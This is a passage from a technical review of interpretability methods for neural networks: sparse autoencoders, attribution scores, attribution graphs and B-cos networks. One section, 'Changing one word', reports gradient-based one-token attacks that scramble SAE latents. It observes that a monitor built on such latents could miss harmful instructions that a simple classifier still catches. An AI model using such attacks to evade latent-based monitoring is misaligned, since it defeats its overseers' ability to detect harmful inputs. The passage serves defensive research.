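where p is the share of pictures activating the latent that have the attribute, and r is the share of pictures with the attribute that activate the latent. For the "wheel" latent, p is 0.40 and r is 0.25, so F₁ is 0.31. Since an SAE may split one attribute among several latents, the researchers also build small groups, usually of up to three, and count a group as active if any of its latents is. Groups matched the annotations better than single latents. They still did worse than classifiers trained directly on CLIP's or DINOv2's outputs, so those outputs contained information about the attributes that the matched latents missed.

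A latent can match a label well by coincidence. The four top pictures for one latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one property. For example, they changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After checking, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If a label is right, the latents matched to it should turn on when the property appears and off when it disappears. Trained SAEs passed this test far more often than an untrained one, which scored close to zero.

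The two tests often disagreed. On the bird pictures with CLIP, larger TopK dictionaries matched the annotations better, up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, SAEs whose groups matched the annotations better were no more likely to respond correctly when an object disappeared. The edits also switched on or off latents matched to attributes that the researchers had left alone, in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The image generator may have caused some of this, but a response to an edit doesn't by itself prove that the latent has the right label.

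The more basic objection is that a list of annotations contains only what the annotators thought to include. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found consistent concepts for grass, helmets and a ship's mast that were missing from a standard collection of annotated object parts, so a comparison with that collection would have counted these concepts as failures. Klotz and colleagues report a similar case in their own data, where latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds regardless of where the colour was. This counts as an error under the annotations, but the network may represent orange without its location. Klotz and colleagues also found a striped breast that the annotators had missed.

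A low match is therefore ambiguous, because the latent may respond to a mix of unrelated things or may represent something the annotators left out. A high match is stronger evidence that the label is right, especially if the latent also responds to edits. Annotations are thus better for testing a particular label than for grading a whole dictionary. To test whether a latent means "wheel", an analyst can remove the wheels from some pictures, add them to others, and check whether the latent responds, even if no annotation covers most of the other latents.

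### Changing one word

Editing a picture tests whether a latent responds when the concept changes, but the latent should also stay the same when the concept doesn't change. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025; EACL 2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this for language models with an attacker who can change one token of a text or add one at the end. The attacker has full access to the language model and the SAE and uses their gradients to find promising replacements. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on texts of 5 to 30 tokens.

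The attacker tries either to make the active latents as different as possible from those of the original text or to make them resemble those of an unrelated text. Li and colleagues measure success by the overlap between two lists of the most active latents. They also tried to switch particular latents on or off. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B, with harmful instructions as the original texts and harmless requests as the unrelated ones.

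Changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text to between 20% and 30%. When the attacker targeted a particular unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. Attacks on single latents succeeded for more than 60% of those chosen, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. The attacks consistently failed only at switching on the latents with the lowest activity, many of which may never be active on any text.

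Ordinary rewording had a milder effect. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to 66–73%, but none of the individual latents the researchers had selected switched on or off. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that latents near the cutoff drop out most easily. The strongest entries in an explanation may therefore remain after a synonym swap even when much of the list changes. Latents that drop out may also have slightly worse labels. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a weak tendency for the lowest label scores to belong to latents that became inactive when a text was combined with other material or made more specific.

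To test whether the attacks also changed the language model, Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on its activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. They also asked the models what the altered texts were about. The answers sometimes changed but rarely reflected the new token.

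They conclude that the SAE's concepts are more fragile than the activations they come from. The evidence is incomplete, because a text can remain harmful while many of its details change. Replacing one word in a ten-word sentence can change its meaning considerably, so it may be correct for the SAE's concepts to change too. The classifiers would not detect this change in meaning, and the check of the models' answers was informal.

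The result is more worrying for anyone who uses SAE concepts to monitor a language model. In Gemma 2 9B, the attack changed most of the top latents but raised the share of harmful instructions that the classifier missed by only 0.8 percentage points. A monitor based on particular latents could therefore miss an instruction that a much simpler classifier would still detect from the same activations. However, the attacker in these experiments had full access to both the language model and the SAE, and texts altered for one model worked noticeably less well on another.

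## Does an attribution score show what a concept causes?

A correct label describes the inputs that activate a latent, but not how the latent affects the output. A latent's activity, attribution and effect are easy to confuse. Its activity is its coefficient zᵢ on a particular input. Its attribution is the number that a formula assigns to it for a particular output. Its effect is the change in that output when a researcher alters the latent and reruns the rest of the network.

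At the last linear layer, the attribution zᵢ(dᵢ·w) equals the effect of removing the latent. Even there, activity alone doesn't show a latent's effect, because a very active latent has no effect if its direction dᵢ is perpendicular to w. In earlier layers, the attribution can differ from the effect, and different attribution formulas may give different scores.

### Four scores for the same concept

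Let F(z) be the output as a function of the coefficients z. The cheapest score is gradient times activation:

zᵢ × ∂F/∂zᵢ

This multiplies the coefficient by the slope of the output at the current input, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every latent. Integrated gradients replace that slope with an average:

zᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂zᵢ on the straight path from 0 to z)

The path starts at a baseline, here the point where every coefficient is zero. For a Shapley value, we start from the same baseline, add the concepts one at a time, and record how much the output changes when concept i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. Thirty concepts have more than 10³² orders, so in practice researchers estimate the average from a sample. Ablation compares the output with and without the concept:

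F(z) − F(z with zᵢ = 0)

Suppose the score for "school bus" is the sum of "wheel" and "yellow" but can't exceed 3, so F = min(3, wheel + yellow). With "wheel" at 3 and "yellow" at 1, the score is 3. The four methods then give:

| Method | Wheel | Yellow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ablation | 2 | 0 | 2 |

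The gradient is zero because the score has already reached its limit, so a small change in either concept doesn't affect it. Integrated gradients follows the straight path from zero, where the score rises only for the first three quarters, so it gives 0.75 × 3 for "wheel" and 0.75 × 1 for "yellow". The Shapley value for "wheel" is the average of the 3 it adds if it comes first and the 2 it adds if it comes second. Ablating "wheel" lowers the score to 1, while ablating "yellow" leaves it at 3.

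All four calculations are correct, but only integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete here. The ablation result of 0 is the right one for predicting what would happen without "yellow", and the results of both complete methods would be misleading for that purpose.

Ablating one concept at a time can also miss causes when either of two concepts is enough to produce the score. If F = min(1, wheel + window) and both concepts have the value 1, ablating either one leaves the score at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values assign 0.5 to each. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of AI assistants, avoids ablation for this reason, since an SAE may split one representation among several latents. The study instead uses steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation or subtracts it. Steering can push activations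 outside their natural range, so the study relies on the direction and consistency of an effect rather than its size.

### Why activity is a poor guide to effect

Researchers often look for latents whose activity rises and falls with some behaviour, then ablate or steer those latents to change it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show why this can fail. In one example, two entries of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. If the entries stood for "wheel" and "road", the strength of "wheel" would predict the output perfectly, but changing "wheel" alone would have no effect. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the two entries would be equal in all of them. The gradient would show that the output doesn't depend on "wheel".

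They tested this on four language models with one SAE each, using tasks such as recalling the capital of a country. For each latent, they compared the gradient's prediction with that of a linear probe, a regression that predicts the output from the latent's activity. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it used only the latent's activity on the last token of the prompt, and many latents were active only on earlier tokens. For those latents it predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

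In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a standard importance method had ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though this ablation changed the activation only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example as an illustration after seeing the overall results.

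The gradient is less reliable for large changes. When the researchers steered by an amount matched to each latent's highest observed activity, the gradient still correctly predicted the direction of the response for nearly every latent. At five times that amount, its prediction was off by more than half its own size for most latents.

A ranking over a whole dataset is even less informative about a single input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that the latents with the highest overall scores were usually inactive in any one sentence, and ablating them where they were inactive changed nothing.

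Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined how the effect of a latent varies from text to text. Ablating latent i always moves the activation along the same line, by −zᵢdᵢ. The later layers turn this into a change Δ in the scores of all possible next tokens, and Δ can be different in every text. To measure the consistency of a latent, the researchers compute

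C = average of cos(Δₐ, Δ_b) over all pairs of texts a and b

If C is near 1, ablating the latent raises and lowers the same tokens everywhere.

They applied this to three SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Some latents were involved in recalling facts, such as the country a city is in. Others, the operational latents, were active during operations that depend on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. In one task, the model had to apply labels that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Ablating nine of the TopK SAE's operational latents lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other latents with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6% on average.

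However, only three of the 239 operational latents the researchers selected pushed the output in a single direction. These figures count a latent once for each task and SAE in which it appeared. Another 74 had scattered effects or a structure too complex to resolve, and 159 didn't fit any category. We would expect a latent that helps with copying to have inconsistent effects, because it has to favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

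The factual latents had more orderly effects. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects that varied along only a few directions, but just 25 of 10,632 had a single consistent direction. These results come from one layer of a small model, and the categories depend on thresholds the researchers set. They are still a good reason not to generalize from a latent's attribution in one text to a claim such as "this latent promotes the word France".

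The effect can also depend on which SAE the analyst trained. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used 15 SAE dictionaries to steer the same behaviour in a model for astronomical images. Results varied between random starts by more than the size of the effect. On average, the dictionaries steered the behaviour less well than a much simpler direction, the difference between the mean activations of two groups of inputs.

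A dictionary direction may be useless for explaining an output even if it matches the true concept. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders on small artificial models, the encoder may fail to activate the matching latent when the concept is present. Ablating that latent would then have no effect, even if the network depends heavily on the concept.

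### What makes an image latent respond

In a vision transformer, the patch where a latent is most active may not contain what activated it, because attention moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studies this in the image part of CLIP. It treats the activity of a latent as the output and uses an attribution method to score each patch of the image. One latent, which the researchers call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attributions pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The researchers report that the latent responds only when such pills appear together with a frowning face.

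The attributions were checked with an insertion test that started from a blank image. Adding the patches with the highest attributions first restored the latent's activity much faster than first adding the patches where the latent had been most active. The best of the four attribution methods compared, which included integrated gradients and an estimate of Shapley values, was designed for transformers and passes scores backwards through the attention layers.

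They also inspected the first 100 latents at each layer by hand. Before layer 9, latents were rarely active in a different part of the image from the part that caused the activity. The share of such mismatches peaked at about 14% at layer 22. For the mismatched latents, the usual picture of active patches would suggest the wrong label, though the judgements were subjective and 100 latents per layer is a small sample. The method traces a latent back to the image but doesn't measure the latent's effect on CLIP's output.

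### What attribution scores can't reveal

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also fail to show whether strengthening a concept would raise or lower the output. Suppose the output depends only on "wheel", which has a strength of 2. In network A, the output equals the strength. In network B, the output rises from 0 to 3 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, then falls by 1 per unit, so it is also 2 at a strength of 2. Both methods assign 2 to "wheel" in both networks, but a slightly stronger "wheel" would raise the output in network A and lower it in network B.

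Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for attributions to input features. It covers every method with two properties. One is completeness relative to a baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline inputs)

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The other property, linearity, requires that if f is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

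The theorem concerns a user who wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls. The user sees only the attributions. Let p be the probability of a right answer that the user can guarantee for every network with the first behaviour, and q the same for the second. Then

p + q ≤ 1

which the user could achieve by tossing a coin. For the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any behaviour near x, some network has both. Complete attributions depend on what the network does all the way to the baseline, so changing the network far from x can produce any attribution without affecting its behaviour near x. Networks with ReLU layers are flexible enough for this.

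The plain gradient is enough to answer such questions for sufficiently small changes, because it depends only on the network near x. It is not guaranteed to be accurate for larger changes, and in the school bus example it did not show the effect of removing "wheel".

A worst-case theorem might not matter much for real networks, so the researchers also tested on eight datasets whether attributions showed if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

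The same argument should apply to concepts in middle layers, as long as the remaining layers are flexible enough. The proof doesn't require the features to be pixels, and we can treat the layers after an SAE as a function of its coefficients. The argument doesn't apply when only a linear layer remains, because a concept's contribution then determines how any change to the concept would affect the output.

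The high accuracy that Guo and colleagues report isn't a counterexample, because they used gradients, which aren't complete in general, and tested particular language models rather than every possible network.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling such questions by running the network on many altered inputs. This kind of testing is more practical with concepts than with pixels. A 224 × 224 image has more than 50,000 pixels to alter, whereas a TopK SAE with k = 32 has at most 32 active latents at one position. A researcher can easily ablate each latent and each of the 496 possible pairs, which would reveal a case like "wheel" and "window" where either concept alone is enough.

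### From single scores to graphs

An attribution for the final output doesn't show the steps in between. An attribution graph tries to show them by linking latents at different layers. Its nodes are the latents active on one input, and the arrow from latent i to a later latent j usually carries a derivative:

Wⱼᵢ = ∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = eⱼ · (J dᵢ)

Here pⱼ is the score that the later encoder gives latent j before the sparsity rule, and eⱼ is the encoder row that computes it. The matrix J contains the derivatives of the layers in between. Multiplying dᵢ by J gives a linear approximation of how those layers transform that direction, and multiplying the result by eⱼ gives its effect on the score of latent j. If one unit of "wheel" raises the score of "vehicle" by 0.5, the arrow from "wheel" to "vehicle" has the value 0.5. This value has the same weaknesses as the gradient, including its failure when a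 later layer saturates.

Marks and colleagues use such estimates to build sparse feature circuits for language models, selecting the latents and connections that matter most for a behaviour. They then test the selection by intervening on it.

Other graphs use transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Each transcoder latent therefore describes part of how the layer turns one into the other. Researchers can substitute transcoders for several layers of a network to get a replacement model, then trace contributions from latent to latent. The transcoders make mistakes, so the graph also includes error nodes, each of which holds the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's prediction on a given input. Adding these differences back makes the replacement model's output on that input identical to the original's.

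The two models can reach the same output in different ways. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(wheel + yellow − 2), which is 2 when "wheel" is 3 and "yellow" is 1. A transcoder that has learned only ReLU(wheel − 2) gives 1, and the error node adds the missing 1. A transcoder that always gives 0 would also match, with an error node of 2. The outputs differ only when something changes, such as when "yellow" is removed. The original layer then gives 1, but the replacement model still gives 2 if its error node stays fixed.

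Small error nodes don't prove that the graph shows the right causes either. If "wheel" and "window" are equally strong in all the training pictures, a transcoder can compute from "window" what the original layer computes from "wheel". It then makes no errors on those pictures, but the graph shows the wrong cause. A transcoder can also skip a step. If the network first computes "vehicle" from "wheel" and then "bus" from "vehicle", a transcoder that writes to several later layers could go straight from "wheel" to "bus".

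A graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test by making the same edits in the original network. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even a successful edit supports a claim only about the effect of that edit, and that explaining what the unedited network does requires further evidence.

### Arrows near the cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tests whether the arrows in an attribution graph predict how later latents change after an edit. These predictions can fail because the TopK rule keeps only the highest-scoring latents. Suppose the later SAE keeps two latents, and the three highest scores are 3.00, 1.00 and 0.99. Removing an earlier latent lowers the second score by 0.02 and leaves the others unchanged. The usual graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second latent's coefficient will fall from 1.00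 to 0.98. Instead, the third latent replaces the second, so the second's coefficient falls to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.99.

Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia language model. For every active latent at 512 text positions, he multiplied its coefficient by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and computed exactly how the latents at the next layer changed. Removing one latent (multiplying by 0) changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, compared with 19–25% for multiplying by 0.9. When a removal changed the selection, the latents that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in the coefficients.

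He scored each prediction by its relative error:

‖predicted change − true change‖ / ‖true change‖

A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change has an error of 1. When one latent was removed, the usual graph had a median error of 0.74 to 0.80 on the five pairs. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all the later latents and then applies the TopK rule again. Its median error was 0.03 to 0.13. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no TopK rule, the usual graph's error was 0.075. Most of its error on the TopK pairs therefore came from ignoring the cutoff, and the derivatives were fairly accurate.

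Better predictions of the latents didn't lead to better predictions of the output. Li wrote the predicted coefficients back into the larger network and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the reconstruction can jump while the network's activation hardly moves, because a change in the reconstruction error cancels most of the jump. Li's test kept the reconstruction error at its old value, much like the fixed error node in the "yellow" example.

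The cutoff also affects comparisons between training runs. Li tried to rebuild the graph of one SAE pair from the graph of another pair that started from different random weights. Using a combination of several latents from the second pair to match each latent in the first, Li recovered about 85% of the graph, measured by squared size. When the second graph included only its own active latents, the figure fell to 47%. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff reversed about three quarters of that drop.

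A missing node in a TopK graph is therefore weak evidence that the concept plays no part, since its latent may have been just below the cutoff. For the same reason, two graphs can look more different than they are. Li recommends that anyone using a graph to predict which latents an edit would turn on or off keep the predicted score changes of all later latents and reapply the TopK rule, as the margin graph does. If only the changed coefficients are needed, it is better to run the network again, which was also faster than the margin graph in most of his timings. The usual graph was more useful for predicting the output, although he tested this on only one grammatical task and one pair of SAEs. He didn't test graphs built from transcoders.

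### Decomposing the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders both learn a second description of the network, which may differ from the original. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = W₁ + W₂ + …

The aim is to find parts of which the network needs only a few on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed a version called stochastic parameter decomposition in 2025. For each part, a small additional network estimates a number gᵢ between 0 and 1 that states how necessary the part is for the current input. Training then multiplies each part by a random number mᵢ between gᵢ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same:

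W′ = m₁W₁ + m₂W₂ + …

A part with gᵢ = 1 stays at full strength, while one with gᵢ = 0 may be partly or completely removed. Training also pushes the gᵢ towards zero, so the method has to find parts that the network can do without on most inputs. Because the random multipliers ablate parts during training, they test many combinations of partial removals. This should expose a case like "wheel" and "window", where removing either is harmless but removing both isn't.

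The weights can also show things that the activations don't, such as whether a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ − 1) or ReLU(h₁ − h₂). But the estimates gᵢ come from training and may be wrong on unusual inputs, and people still have to work out what each part does.

In published work, the method has been tested on much smaller networks than SAEs have. In the 2025 paper, researchers tested it mainly on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, a follow-up from the same year, extended it to GPT-2 small and found parts related to concepts such as golf and basketball. This is a much weaker result than recovering a known mechanism, because nobody knows the correct decomposition of GPT-2.

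## Can a network be built so that its concept explanation is exact?

When researchers explain an ordinary network with an SAE, the reconstruction error belongs to no concept, and biases in later layers make each concept's contribution ambiguous. FaCT, the image classifier by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, avoids both problems by changing the network. Its later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction and have no biases, so the contributions add up exactly. The explanation is exact only in this sense, and it describes the rebuilt network rather than the original.

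### The B-cos layer

An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replaced it with the B-cos unit:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input x points in the same direction. The designer chooses B. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With B = 2, an input at 60° to the weights gives only half the linear output, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. The output is at most the length of x, which it reaches only when x and ŵ point the same way. Training for high scores on the right class therefore turns the weights towards patterns that occur in pictures of that class.

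For any particular input the cosine is just a number, so we can group it with the weights:

output = w(x) · x, with w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ

A layer contains many such units, so it multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input. If a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the first two layers, three layers in a row give

output = W₃(a₂) W₂(a₁) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

Multiplying the three matrices gives a single matrix W(x), and each input's contribution is its value times the matching entry of W(x).

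The explanation is exact only if no layer adds a constant. Böhle and colleagues therefore removed the learned biases from every layer. Batch normalisation also subtracts an average that stays fixed after training, so they removed that subtraction too. They could keep attention because, for a given input, it is a weighted sum. When they left the biases in some small B-cos networks with batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores, so a list of contributions without them would have missed most of the reason for the prediction.

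Vision transformers are still an exception because they add a positional embedding to each patch. This vector encodes where the patch lies, and its effect on the score doesn't come from any pixel. Böhle and colleagues leave transformers without such embeddings to future work. Böhle and colleagues also add a fixed constant to every class score before converting it to a probability. With 1,000 classes this constant is about −6.9, but it doesn't affect the order of the classes because it is the same for all of them.

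### The sparse autoencoder inside the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues start from a trained B-cos network and freeze its weights. They then train a TopK SAE without offsets on the activations h at one layer:

z = TopK(ReLU(Eh)), ĥ = Dz

For any given input, ReLU and TopK multiply each entry of Eh by 1 or 0, so the coefficients z are also an input-dependent matrix times h.

Next, the later layers receive ĥ instead of h, which keeps the reconstruction error out of the output. The later layers are B-cos layers, so the score of class c is a vector w_c, which depends on ĥ, times ĥ itself:

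score = w_c · ĥ = z₁(w_c · d₁) + z₂(w_c · d₂) + …

This is the formula for the last linear layer of an ordinary network, without the offset and error terms, and it holds at any layer. Each position in an image has its own coefficients, so a concept's contribution is the sum of its contributions at all positions.

The same reasoning applies from concepts back to pixels. A concept's activity is a matrix times h, and h is a matrix times the pixels, so multiplying the matrices splits the activity into pixel contributions. With SAEs at two layers, the activity of a late concept also splits into contributions from early concepts. In one picture of a school bus, an early "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the class score, and an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activity of a late "wheel" concept.

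For the vision transformer, the pixel contributions probably don't add up completely, because FaCT uses one of the B-cos transformers that Böhle and colleagues released. The concept contributions should still add up to the class score, since the positional embedding enters before the SAE.

### What it costs in accuracy

FaCT has two costs, one for the B-cos layers and one for the SAE. Böhle and colleagues measured the first on ImageNet, comparing each B-cos network with its ordinary counterpart:

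| Network | Training epochs | B-cos accuracy (%) | Difference from ordinary network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5 | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2 | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5 | −5.0 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 90 | 60.0 | −10.3 |
| Vision transformer, large | 90 | 75.1 | −0.7 |

The loss in accuracy was small for large transformers and for convolutional networks with the short training schedule. It was larger for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design whose training schedule other researchers had tuned for the ordinary version. Much of the loss may come from the missing biases rather than the cosine. When Böhle and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks without biases for 90 epochs, the B-cos versions were at most 0.6 points worse and often better.

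Adding the SAE lowered accuracy further, by less than 3%, and barely slowed the network. DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without the SAE and 108 to 112 seconds with it.

### Deleting concepts from FaCT

To test whether FaCT's contributions identify the most important concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance from 400 test pictures in 50 classes. They ranked the same concepts in the same network by FaCT's contributions, by saliency (which uses the derivative of the class score), and by Sobol indices. Deleting by contribution lowered the top class score and the accuracy fastest in both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, and its lead was largest at early layers.

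However, the test compared FaCT with weak baselines. Saliency measures the effect per unit of a small change in a concept, so it can rank a concept first even if the concept is barely active and deleting it hardly matters. Gradient times activation would have been a fairer baseline. The Sobol indices were rough estimates, because computing limits restricted the researchers to 4 sampling designs, whereas CRAFT uses 32. Even with 4, each picture required more than 32,000 runs of the network. The test does show a practical advantage of FaCT, which computes all its contributions without this sampling.

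### Latents that are always active

At early layers, deleting just the few always-active latents made accuracy collapse. These latents probably stand in for the SAE's missing offset, and they can make up most of an explanation without helping a reader tell one picture from another. For example, suppose a bus has the activation (10, 11), a truck has (11, 10), and the score for "bus" is h·w, where h is the activation and w = (1, 2). The scores are 32 and 31. With an offset of (10, 10), the latents need to represent only the differences between pictures. Without one, an SAE might use a latent with the direction (1, 1) and a coefficient of 10 on both pictures. The explanation of the bus is still exact, but this latent contributes 30 of its 32 points and contributes the same 30 to the truck's score.

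The missing offsets may not be the only cause. TopK can also end up selecting the same latents repeatedly, and the researchers also saw always-active latents in early experiments with ordinary L1 SAEs. Training otherwise identical SAEs with and without an offset would help separate these causes. The sum of concept contributions would stay exact with an offset in the decoder alone, as long as the explanation listed the offset's contribution as a separate item.

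The always-active latents could also have determined the result of the deletion test, since any method that ranked them first would have easily outperformed the others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore repeated the test at early layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with these latents protected from deletion. The collapse disappeared, but deleting the other concepts in order of contribution still caused a steeper drop than deleting them in order of saliency or Sobol indices.

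Böhle and colleagues had seen constants return in a similar way in B-cos networks without SAEs. Some of the networks learned to raise the scores of all classes using the edges of the image, which every picture has, and then lower the scores of the wrong classes using features of the object. The pixel contributions correctly highlighted the edges, but readers learned little about the object from them. The researchers removed the edges from the explanations by subtracting the average explanation over all classes. They also changed the training targets so that the best score for a wrong class was 0 instead of a large negative number, which encouraged the networks to use evidence for the right class.

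### What an exact contribution predicts

Suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 has weights (0.6, 0.8), and its inputs are 3 for "wheel" and 4 for "yellow". The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. "Wheel" contributes 1.8 and "yellow" 3.2.

Removing "yellow" changes the input to (3, 0). The cosine falls to 0.6 and the output to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, so the output drops by 3.92, which is more than the 3.2 that "yellow" contributed. The other 0.72 comes from "wheel", whose contribution falls from 1.8 to 1.08 because its weight depends on the whole input. The contributions therefore add up exactly to the unit's output for the original input, but subtracting the contribution of "yellow" doesn't give the output without it.

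Other methods can also give an exact sum. For the input (4, 3), the same unit has an output of 4.61, and three ways of scoring the inputs give:

| Method | Wheel | Yellow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.66 | 2.95 | 4.61 |
| Drop in output after removal | 2.69 | 3.17 | 5.86 |

B-cos contributions and integrated gradients both add up to the output, apart from rounding, but only integrated gradients ranks "yellow" above "wheel". So requiring contributions to add up exactly does not determine a unique explanation, even for a single unit whose formula we know.

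Differences like this also occur in full networks. Böhle and colleagues arranged nine pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the right picture. In a B-cos ResNet-50, the network's own contributions placed 90.2% there, compared with 57.5% for integrated gradients. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends B-cos layers to networks for graph data, argues that the B-cos decomposition is meaningful as well as formally exact, because a unit responds strongly only when its weights match its input. The grid test supports this argument for locating objects in an image but doesn't test what would happen if a concept were missing.

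A pixel's contribution also depends on which colour is encoded as zero. In the usual RGB format, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so its contribution is always 0, and a black tyre could never contribute to "wheel". Böhle and colleagues solved this by giving each pixel six values: the three colour values and 1 minus each of them.

Exact contributions also don't determine which concepts the network uses. FaCT's later layers receive the reconstructed activation, not the list of latents. The two school bus dictionaries, one with "yellow" and one with "yellow wheel", would therefore give the same score but different exact contributions.

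### A rebuilt network with some unreadable concepts

FaCT can't explain a classifier already in use without changing it. The classifier first needs B-cos layers and then an SAE, and each change can alter its predictions. Even a rebuilt network with the same accuracy could make different mistakes or reach the same answers in another way. FaCT is better suited to people choosing a network for a new task who can accept a small loss of accuracy to get an explanation whose concept contributions add up exactly to the network's output.

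Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest tracing what each concept that got low ratings in the user study contributes to different predictions. A concept that is hard to interpret would matter less if it contributed little than if it determined many predictions.

They also question the two-stage training. The SAE learns to reconstruct the activations of a frozen network, so the network cannot adapt to the concepts. They propose training the whole of FaCT from scratch, with an added term that favours interpretable concepts. This might reduce the loss of accuracy, but it would also push the network towards whatever the added term measures, which may not be what people understand.

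They also propose using more stable SAEs, such as archetypal ones, and comparing SAE designs with FaCT, because the contributions it computes add no approximation error of their own. They expect the method to work for language too, since researchers have already applied both its components to text.

### B-cos layers in language models

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao et al., 2025) modifies three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. It removes all biases, replaces the linear layers with B-cos layers, removes the activation functions just before the output, and trains the resulting models on a classification task with B = 1.5. The class score is then a sum of contributions from the tokens of the text. The explanation is in terms of words instead of concepts, so it corresponds to FaCT's pixel contributions without the SAE.

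The B-cos version of BERT lost about 1% accuracy at classifying news topics and detecting hate speech, but on film reviews its accuracy fell from 94.06% to 89.85%. Converting the model and then training it on unlabelled text for 20 epochs before training it on the task raised the film review accuracy to 91.75%, but required much more training.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanations by masking the most important tokens. The probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 14.63 points more than with the best other method on ordinary BERT. Part of this difference could be due to the network, because a model that relies on fewer words should lose more when those words are masked. But the B-cos contributions also did better than every other method tested on the same B-cos model. On news topics, the probability fell by 64 points, compared with 58 for the second-best method.

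The conversion also changed what the model relied on. In the hate speech data, 49% of the test texts containing the word "black" were labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT labeled 53% of them toxic, the B-cos version with B = 1.5 labeled 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 labeled 74%. A larger B makes the model concentrate on fewer words, which shortens the explanation but may also make the model depend more on a misleading word. Converting the model made this problem worse, but the resulting exact explanation can help reveal it.

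In these experiments, Wang and colleagues tested only models that classify whole texts, not B-cos versions of models that generate text, such as GPT-2 or Llama.

### Choosing the concepts in advance

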